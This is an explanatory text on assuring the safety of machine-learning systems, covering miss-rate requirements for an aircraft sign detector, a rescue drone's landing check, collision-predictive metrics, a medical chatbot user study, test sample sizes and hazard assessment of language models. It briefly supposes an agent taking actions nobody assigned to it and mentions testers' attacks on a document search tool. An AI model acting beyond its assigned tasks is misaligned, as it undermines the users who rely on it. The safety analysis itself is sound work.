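*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, seems to disagree with Pai. It calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. The two views are compatible if the white paper's claim is about how developers obtain a network, which depends on the examples they happen to collect, and Pai's is about how the finished network behaves.

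Pai's definition is sound, but it would also give a failure probability to an ordinary program with a bug. In practice, engineers can usually find and fix the bug, whereas a trained network will probably keep making some errors however long they work on it. A system that relies on the network therefore needs an estimate of its error rate. Pai proves that when every wrong answer counts the same, the failure probability equals the *generalisation error*, the expected share of wrong answers on inputs from actual use. Testers can estimate it from the miss rate on test images, as long as those images represent the mission. If the mission changes, for example because the airline starts flying to other airports, the estimate may no longer hold.

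### From a limit per sign to a limit per image

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Write *m* for the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent of each other, the number of misses in *n* images follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

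the sum, from *i* = 7 to *n* = 12, of C(*n*, *i*) × *m*ⁱ × (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *n*. For instance, there are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12.

The result has to stay below 2 in 10,000. It reaches that value when *m* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90 per cent of images. The largest terms of the sum are then:

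| Misses in 12 images | Probability if *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 0.0000502 |

The failure rate is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. This margin can disappear if the mission changes. If each flight met ten signs instead of two, the same allowance of 4 in 10,000 per flight would lower the limit to 4 in 100,000 per sign, and a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would no longer meet it.

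The team could also change the number of detections it requires. Pai reads the miss-rate limits off a graph, which gives about 0.087 if the software needs 7 detections and 0.177 if it needs 5. The binomial formula gives slightly stricter limits, 0.083 and 0.173, so a team should calculate them rather than copy them from the graph. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination fails at about 4 in 10,000 signs, twice the allowed failure rate.

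Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. This allows at most two misses per set. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the ratio at one sign in nine, even though the software can still confirm a sign after six misses. The ratio may be useful as a warning, but it can't be a strict limit for every approach to a sign.

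### How many images to test

A test gives only an estimate of the miss rate. To decide how many images it needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true value. If the estimate may be wrong by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, the number of independent images has to be at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets δ at 1 in 1,000. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. The formula gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up. If a network misses the sign in 10 per cent of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2 per cent, within the limit of 12.4 per cent. Halving the tolerance would require four times as many images.

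Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it usually requires more images than a test needs. Pai suggests the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require only about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1 and the same δ. The choice of δ is also partly a convention. Pai matches it to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but δ is the chance that a test misleads the team, and the derivation doesn't connect that chance to how often an alert may fail.

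The images also have to be independent and representative of actual use. Taking 12 images while approaching each of 2,200 signs would produce more than 26,393 images, but the 12 images of each sign, taken within 1.2 seconds, show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent.

### Misses that come together

The same similarity affects the binomial formula. If glare or dirt hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next, and a network that always gives the same output for the same input will tend to repeat its mistake. The table below shows how much this matters for different patterns of misses. In every row, the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, as Pai's requirement allows, and the software needs 6 detections out of 12.

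| Pattern of misses | Signs the software fails to confirm | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each miss is independent | 0.005% | A quarter |
| The network always misses 1 sign in 100, and its other misses are independent | 1.0% | 50 times |
| Half of all misses are followed by another miss | 1.1% | 54 times |
| The network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none | 10% | 500 times |
| Misses always come in groups of 7 at the same sign | 17% | 857 times |

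Even short runs of misses, lasting two images on average, are enough to exceed the limit by a wide margin.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the independence condition isn't met, but defends the requirements in two ways. First, they meet the safety objective "by construction", because Pai derived them from it mathematically. Second, Pai uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the finished component on realistic, correlated data without assuming independence.

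The first defence doesn't work, because the derivation linking 0.1 to the safety objective assumes independence. All five networks in the table meet the requirement for single images, but only one meets the objective. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure, so any network meeting the requirements must be at least as safe as the random one. The table contradicts this as well. Pai is also wrong to claim that 0.1 is the minimum that safety requires, because a network that misses every second image has a miss rate of 0.5 but always supplies the six detections the software needs.

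The second defence is better because Pai's requirements include the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, and a test on whole approaches would reveal clusters of misses. But the evidence for safety then comes from that test, and the 0.1 figure is only a target to guide the developer. Testers would also need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit.

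A team can set a limit on the miss rate for single images that holds however the misses are distributed. Twelve images contain 12*m* misses on average, and each failure to confirm a sign requires at least seven misses, so the failure rate cannot exceed 12*m*/7. To keep this below 2 in 10,000, *m* has to be below about 0.00012, or one miss in 8,600 images. That is more than 800 times stricter than Pai's requirement and probably unachievable for a camera in fog and glare. The right limit for a real network is between these two and depends on how its misses cluster.

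Research on road vehicles suggests that missed detections will cluster. Standard tracking software assumes that detections at successive moments are independent, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic for complex detectors and describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. Some misses are brief, however. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector misses in one image but finds in the images just before and after. Such single misses do little harm under a rule of 6 in 12.

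*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and compared how collisions were affected by the detection rate and by the length of the gaps between detections. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

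Some safety assessments therefore set limits on sequences of misses. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion, so a team that assumed independence would have no reason to improve the detector.

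*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case that keeps the two levels separate by setting a limit on the dangerous sequence and relating that limit to errors in single images through a stated formula, the *linking expression*. The formula can differ between conditions. For the sign detector, the binomial formula might be a fair approximation in clear daylight, while in low sun a team could treat all 12 images as a single trial. Reviewers could then challenge each condition's assumption separately.

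### False alarms and look-alike signs

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a "No Entry" sign is present. It assumes that the camera works, that no data are lost or corrupted in transit, and that nothing in view resembles the sign. Pai intends to add false detections and wrong classifications later, and says that leaving them out makes the current requirements too optimistic.

False alarms could change the choice of rule. Suppose that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5 per cent of images without one, that these errors are independent, and that the aircraft taxis for ten minutes, which is 500 separate windows of 1.2 seconds. If the rule requires 6 detections, the crew would get a false alert in about one of every 180 taxi operations. If it requires 5, they would get one in about every 11. Requiring 5 allows a higher miss rate per image, as calculated above, but pilots who hear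 a false alert every few days may start to ignore the alerts.

The assumption of independence is just as unreliable for false detections. A look-alike sign beside a taxiway could cause false detections in all 12 images and set off an alert every time an aircraft passes. No rule for counting images would prevent these alerts. The developer would have to train the network on such signs or give the system another source of information, such as an airport map.

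False alarms can rise steeply when a team sets a monitor to miss few errors. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor that checks a 3D object detector for errors. The monitor's false alarm rate was 24 per cent when it caught half of the errors, 64 per cent when it caught 90 per cent, and 76 per cent when it caught 95 per cent. The fault tree therefore needs a limit for false alarms too.

### The drone's landing check

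The rescue drone needs the opposite kind of rule. The aircraft system waits for several detections before it alerts the pilot, but the drone should refuse to land after only a few, because it descends automatically when the detector finds nobody. Suppose that it takes ten images while it hovers at 30 metres and refuses to descend if at least two of them show a person. Leaving aside people who walk in later, the check fails if the detector finds the person in one image or none. If misses are independent, the probability is

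*m*¹⁰ + 10 × *m*⁹ × (1 − *m*).

The limit of one failure in 2,000 occupied landings would then permit a miss rate of about 0.35. The detector that misses only people under foil blankets, who are one in ten of those on the landing spot, has a miss rate of 0.1, well below what is permitted. But the check fails at one in ten occupied landings, which is 200 times the limit.

The rescue service should therefore set the limit for the whole check and calculate the limit this implies for each group of people. Even if the detector found everyone else every time, the check could fail for at most 1 in 200 people under blankets and still meet the overall limit. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 600 staged landings without a failure. The landings would need to vary the blankets, ground and light, because 600 flights over the same blanket on the same afternoon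 would mostly repeat one result.

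## Checking that a good score means safe use

A detector can meet its recall limit without making the mission any safer. The limit is useful only if recall and the mission measure improve and worsen together. To check this, a team can run several versions of the model, or one version in several conditions, and record both numbers each time. The team should look for cases where recall improves but the mission outcome doesn't.

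Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rescue service compares three detectors for mission B, the landing with medical supplies. It stages 200 landings for each detector, always with a volunteer on the landing spot. In 20 of them, the volunteer lies under a foil blanket. As before, the drone does not descend if the detector finds a person in at least two of the ten images. To keep the volunteers safe, the software logs any order to descend without carrying it out.

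| Detector | Recall per image, no blanket | Recall per image, under a blanket | Recall over all images | Orders to descend onto a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 81% | 20 |
| B | 99% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| C | 85% | 75% | 84% | 5 |

Detector B has the highest recall but is no safer than A, because the two-image rule already protected everyone without a blanket. C has lower recall than B but leads to a quarter as many dangerous orders. The team should therefore choose a detector by recall per landing instead, and repeat the comparison with new landings.

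### Scoring errors by their effect on the planned path

Standard scores for self-driving car detectors count missing a car parked far away the same as missing one braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring errors by how much they change the car's planned path. They trained a planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. The planner uses a map and a list of objects to estimate how likely the car is to be at each place over the next few seconds.

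Testers run the planner once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reports. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of place *x* in the first run and *Q*(*x*) for its probability in the second. The difference between the two plans at one moment is

the sum of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all places *x*.

The metric, called *planning KL-divergence*, adds up these differences over the moments ahead. Suppose the planner gives driving on a 90 per cent chance and stopping a 10 per cent chance on a clear road. If a false detection ahead of the car changes this to 50 per cent each, the difference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The same false detection behind the car would probably leave the plan unchanged and score 0.

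Philion and colleagues checked the metric against human judgement. They picked 75 scenes in which the metric and the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard score for detectors, ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders. Online workers judged which set was more dangerous, and 79 per cent of their 730 responses matched the new metric's ranking. However, some of their comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger, not collisions.

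Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, counted collisions in a simulator. They trained eight types of detector, saved each at two stages of training, and had all 16 versions drive the same simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving took three days per detector, while the scores took about four minutes to calculate, so a score that reliably predicted collisions would save a lot of time.

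Schreier and colleagues tested two simpler metrics of the same kind as planning KL-divergence, but didn't test planning KL-divergence itself. Both metrics measure the distance in metres between the path planned with the true objects and the path planned with the detected ones.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier simulations. Their metric, which doesn't use a planner, gives a high score if the detector's box covers the whole object as seen from the car and doesn't place the object further away than it is. They average this score with the nuScenes Detection Score.

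The table below shows how strongly each metric correlated with collisions. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Metric | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (adds errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.91 | 0.81 |
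| Average precision, with more weight on nearby objects | 0.96 | not tested |
| Coverage of the object, averaged with the nuScenes score | not tested | 0.93 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.77 | not tested |
| Distance between the ends of planned paths | 0.65 | not tested |

Giving more weight to errors near the car seems to help, but the planner-based metrics did worse than the standard ones, possibly because they average over the whole drive, so long stretches of small, harmless differences can hide a short dangerous one. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 16 detectors. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.44 to 0.92 for the value of 0.77 and 0.74 to 0.97 for the value of 0.90. The true intervals are probably wider, because pairs of detectors share a design.

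Liao and colleagues also found a case in which a model's detection score got worse but its collision rate improved. They changed the training objective of SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path, to give more weight to the parts of objects nearest the car. Its nuScenes Detection Score fell from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, and its collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. A team that chose by detection score would have kept the version with more collisions. These results are averages over ten training runs, but the collisions are calculated from recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the car.

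A team can't work out from a correlation alone, even a strong one, how much harm a better score will prevent. Liao and colleagues estimate that, by raising a detection score by 7.5 points, roadside sensors would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They convert points to collisions by multiplying an assumed correlation of 0.8 by the ratio of the spread in collisions to the spread in scores. But the spread in collisions they use is random year-to-year variation, which would exist even if every car had the same detector. By the same formula, a gain of about 15 points would eliminate collisions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions, and a team should not use this method to set a safety target.

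A planner-based score also depends on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a low-compute and a full version of a car's perception, image by image, with two systems making the driving decisions. Switching to the full version changed the quality of both systems' decisions on 79 images, and on 40 of these it improved one system's decision and worsened the other's. The full version found objects that the low-compute one had missed, but it also added false ones. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing planner-based scores only when they come from the same planner, and checking that planner first.

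For mission B, the planner is only a rule for when to descend, so the team can score the decision directly, as in the staged landings, without measuring distances between paths.

### Choosing the outcome to compare with

Whether a metric seems to work also depends on the outcome the team compares it with. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight driving models on two tests. In the *open-loop* test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the path doesn't change what happens in the scene. In the *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the path, so each decision affects what the car meets next and small errors can build up.

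The overall open-loop score ranked the eight models in almost the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, while its route-progress component had 0.83. SafeDrive had the best collision score but dropped from third place in the open-loop test to fifth in the closed-loop test because the simulator penalises slow driving.

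The closed-loop result is a *driving score*, which combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other faults, so it can't show on its own whether the collision score predicts collisions. A cautious car can have few collisions and still get a poor driving score. The collision scores were also close together, between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent, which makes any correlation hard to detect. *iPad* (2025) found that offline collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop results across 20 saved versions of a driving model, but those results were the driving score and the share of successful runs, which don't measure collisions alone.

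Schreier and colleagues reported both collisions and the driving score. Giving nearby objects more weight strengthened the metric's correlation with collisions but weakened its correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favoured defensive cars that completed less of the route. For mission B, the rescue service should likewise compare its metrics separately with descents onto a person and with late deliveries. If it combined the two into one outcome, faster deliveries could hide a more dangerous landing check.

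### Language models alone and with people

When people decide what to do with a model's output, the outcome also depends on them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

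The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

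The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
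| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a language model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

The table shows that participants often told the model too little, and that when the model suggested a relevant condition, many left it out of their answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants supplied more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

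Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic where its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

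The study is limited because participants read about an illness instead of having one, and developers have since replaced all three models. Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition matched. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to match. The gap for the level of care doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence, because people in all four groups answered the same questions under the same scoring rules.

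### Tests with real users

The study by Bean and colleagues suggests a design that suits many missions, which compares people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. If people do no better with the model than without it, the model has not helped the mission, however well it performs alone. If the model alone does better than people using it, the team should look for what goes wrong in the interaction.

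The US government is asking for this kind of evidence. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, called for proposals for a system to test AI models against benchmarks for particular missions. As Peck reported for Military Times, the system has to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under stress and with a failing network. According to ExecutiveGov, vendors also have to propose ways to identify the capabilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks and define clear scoring. The call doesn't prove that such benchmarks predict how missions go.

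For mission A, the hillside search, the rescue service could have one group of volunteers watch the drone's video without marks and another group watch it with marks. It could then compare how often each group, and the detector alone, fail to detect the missing person.

The trial needs a realistic workload. With the false alarm rate used earlier, an operator reviews about 5,000 marks in a day's search, nearly all of them false. If half the marks in the trial were real, volunteers would learn to expect a person and look more carefully than they would in a real search. The service should measure performance in both the first and seventh hours of a shift, with the radio on. In mission B, the caller should have a casualty to treat while the drone descends.

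### Sampling for averages and searching for worst cases

To estimate average performance, test conditions have to occur as often as they do in the mission, so 30 per cent of the test flights for mission A should take place in patchy snow. A team can test rare conditions more often than that if it then weights the results by how often each condition occurs in the mission. Suppose half of the staged landings involve blankets, and the landing check fails in 8 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The average failure rate over the trials is about 4 per cent. In the mission, only one person in ten on the landing spot is under a blanket, so the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.89 per cent.

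Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst cases. If a dangerous combination of low sun and snow occurs once in 1,000 landings, 300 random landings have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Testers therefore have to search for such cases. They can start from the hazard analysis, test at the limits of the ODD, and make one condition harder at a time until the system fails.

Scores can help to decide which failures to examine first. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of an error. If the car closes on an object at speed *v*, the object is *R* metres away and the car takes *t* seconds to react, the braking needed for an object moving at constant speed is

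*v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)).

A car travelling at 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, can stop for an object it first detects 50 metres away by braking gently, at about 1.1 metres per second squared. If it first detects the object at 10 metres, it must brake at 7.1, which is close to an emergency stop. For false detections, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed the car would lose. In two sets of recorded drives, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose, so testers could examine the remaining errors first. They present the metrics as a way to screen errors, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

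Scores based on danger can also reveal failures that the usual metrics miss. *EPSM* (2025) constructs a scene in which the detector misses one vehicle on a collision course but finds most of the others. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a score based on the danger from each object falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

Testers should keep the results of a deliberate search for failures out of the average score. Finding 12 failures in 100 deliberately hard attempts does not mean that the system will fail 12 per cent of the time in its mission. The search shows that these failures exist and what triggers them. To estimate how often the triggers occur, the team needs operating records or trials with realistic sampling.

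### How many trials without a failure

For rare and serious failures, a team usually hopes to see none at all during testing. But a clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with a clean test, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

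(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small *p*.

By the *rule of three*, a team that runs 300 trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 in 100. The team needs 3/0.0002, or 15,000, trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the aircraft sign detector meets its limit of 2 failures in 10,000 signs. The 26,393 images calculated earlier can't replace these trials, because testing on them limits the miss rate for single images, not the failure rate for signs.

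If failures occur, the number rises:

| Failures seen | Independent trials needed to support a limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |

The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it repeats a failed test until the system passes, a system exactly at the limit has a 23 per cent chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 5 per cent on a single attempt. If the team changes the model after a failure, it also has to restart the count, unless it can show that the earlier results still apply.

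A system that only just meets its limit will nearly always fail this test. Its true failure rate has to be about a quarter of the limit for an even chance of passing, and about 1/28 of the limit for a 90 per cent chance. Developers should know this before they agree to a target.

For mission B, the limit is one failure in 2,000 occupied landings, so the service would need 6,000 staged landings without a failure. With 200 landings a year and somebody on the landing spot in 1 of every 50, normal use would take 1,500 years to produce 6,000 occupied landings. The amount of testing required is another reason to add a second, independent protection, since the team can then set a looser limit for each.

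Small numbers of collisions also make it hard to compare systems. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested five ways of running a car's detector in 465 simulated drives each. The best had 2 preventable collisions and the worst had 8. If those two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in nine, and comparing the best and worst of five makes such a gap more likely. The drives were also not fully independent, because each set of 465 covered 155 routes three times each. The paper sensibly limits its claims to braking behaviour and makes none about driving safety.

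### What simulation can add

In simulation, a team can repeat a dangerous event thousands of times and change one condition at a time without hurting anyone. Simulation can also show which component limits the system's performance. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners drove a simulated car with perfect information about the objects in view. One succeeded in 89.7 per cent of events and the other in only 56.8 per cent. Improving the detector alone is therefore unlikely to make the second planner reliable. When the researchers improved three detectors, the first planner did better with all three, but the second did better with only two.

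Testing on recorded data takes even fewer resources, but it can't show how a system's actions affect what its sensors detect next. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, says that recordings can support a comparison of perception, but a claim about driving also needs evidence on how commands, motion and later observations interact. As a compromise, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, generated images from positions near those the car might reach after four seconds, and scored the planner on both these images and the original recordings.

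Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for the best score from recordings alone. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path was almost unrelated to the results. But the closed-loop results came from another simulator, and the collisions that Schreier and colleagues counted were also simulated, so none of these correlations shows that a metric predicts crashes on real roads.

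For the same reason, 15,000 simulated landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is low in the simulator. If its designers left out foil blankets, the runs provide no evidence about casualties under them. The team should stage some of the same landings in reality and compare the results for each condition. Suppose the simulator predicts that the check fails in 1 in 50 landings with a blanket, but the check fails in 5 of 20 real ones. The team should then stop using simulated results for blankets until it finds the cause of the difference.

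Simulated people need even more checking. The review found 107 studies that compared sensors or perception between test settings, 34 that compared safety outcomes such as collisions, and only one that compared how people behaved. In the medical study, the simulated patients did much better than real participants. A simulated caller who always watches the drone will make the abort button seem to work well, so the rescue service has to measure how quickly real rescuers press it while treating someone.

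## Language models and agents without a single mission

A rescue service can write a mission statement for its drone because it knows what the drone is for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know everything its model will be used for. One customer may use the model to summarise contracts, another to answer patients' questions, and another to write fraudulent emails. The developer has to decide whether to release the model before most of these uses exist, so it has no single mission from which to derive hazards, base rates or limits on errors.

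Some safety engineers argue that risk can be assessed only for a stated use. Developers of the most capable models instead test for dangerous capabilities before anyone has chosen a use.

### Assessing each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits first published in March 2023, Khlaaf argues for use-based assessment because a general model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to evaluate it as a whole. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

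Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the word "safety". Many call a model safe if it is *aligned*, meaning it pursues the goals and values people intend. To a safety engineer this is an ordinary system requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers need to know that the system drives a car to write that safety requirement.

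Khlaaf therefore extends the operational design domain (ODD) from vehicles to AI in general, with five categories:

- **Application**, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents**, including the people whose data the system processes and the exact role of any human supervisor.
- **Vector**, the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data or the user interface.
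- **Protected characteristics**, such as age, disability or race.
- **Assets**, such as money, data or computing equipment.

Assessors evaluate the risks of each application separately. They go through the categories, consider how the entries interact, and rate each hazard with the matrix from MIL-STD-882E. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training images for a skin cancer classifier do not properly represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the vector is training data, and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that the classifier may miss a cancer on darker skin, which Khlaaf rates as critical and probable, a high risk in the matrix.

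The method is a lot of work, because a single application has more than 6,000 combinations of user, vector, characteristic and asset, even if assessors count only the main entries. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard. A more basic difficulty is that an ODD limits only what the designers promise. A company can exclude advice on weapons from its model's permitted uses, but somebody who wants that advice will ignore the exclusion.

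### Assessing capabilities before any use

The best argument for capability-based assessment is that malicious users have their own missions. An *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, may also take actions that nobody assigned to it. Either way, the possible harm depends on what the model can do, and the developer's intended use is a poor guide to it. The harm can even come before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

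OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A model that reaches the framework's "High" or "Critical" threshold triggers specific commitments.

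Anthropic, another developer, began with a similar scheme. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, provides for risk reports and external review of them. Such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

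A capability result doesn't show how often people will try to misuse the model or how often they will succeed, so it isn't an estimate of risk. The thresholds also cover only severe harms. A model far below all of them could still leave a drug allergy out of a hospital discharge letter. To judge whether a harm is plausible, assessors still have to imagine who would use the model, for what purpose, and what obstacles they would face. In effect, they write a short list of hostile missions and test for those.

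### How the two approaches fit together

Capability frameworks already take some account of use. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the framework requires security controls for any model with High biological or chemical capability, but it requires safeguards against misuse only if OpenAI deploys the model externally. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, as it explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

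The dispute is narrower than it looks because Khlaaf objects to evaluating a model for every conceivable task, while developers test for only a few severe dangers. Developers can use those tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. An organisation that adopts the model can then write a mission statement for its own use of the model and assess the hazards of that use, with the developer's results as evidence about foreseeable misuse.

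The two sides still disagree about whether passing the capability tests makes a model "safe". According to the argument from harm and exposure, it doesn't, because passing shows only that the model probably lacks certain dangerous abilities. A hospital that uses the model for discharge letters still has to find out how often the letters are wrong and who checks them.

### A document search tool for analysts

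Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) give an example of a use-based assessment of a language model in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that supports the US government, and prepared the analysis for the Department of Defense's developmental testers. The system they analyse uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer based on them.

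In the fictional case, an intelligence organisation wants the tool for its analysts, and the slides use business intelligence as a stand-in. One analyst looks for trends in competitors' activities and recommends a response to a supervisor. Another must answer senior leaders' questions quickly. An *activity diagram* shows the steps of the analysts' work, with a star on each step that uses the tool, so testers can concentrate on the hazards of those steps.

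A second diagram traces a single query. The user enters a question, the tool produces an answer, the user acts on it or makes a decision, and harm may follow. Charnetzki and Pomales place hazards and protections along this sequence. Access controls and training come before the question, and checks come after the answer. The user also needs some way to correct or override a bad answer before acting.

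They applied STPA, the hazard analysis method that starts from losses, to hazards described in the literature and arrived at six scenarios. For a particular system, AI specialists rate how likely each scenario is on technical grounds, and users rate how badly it would affect the mission. The ratings for the fictional case were:

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
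| A poor answer goes undetected | High | High | User tests; correctness of answers; quality of the search |
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | High | Moderate | Attacks by testers; published benchmarks |
| A user relies on the tool too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests that include measures of trust |
| A user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | User tests of corrections and fallbacks |
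| A user does something unauthorised with the tool | Low | Moderate | Attacks by testers |
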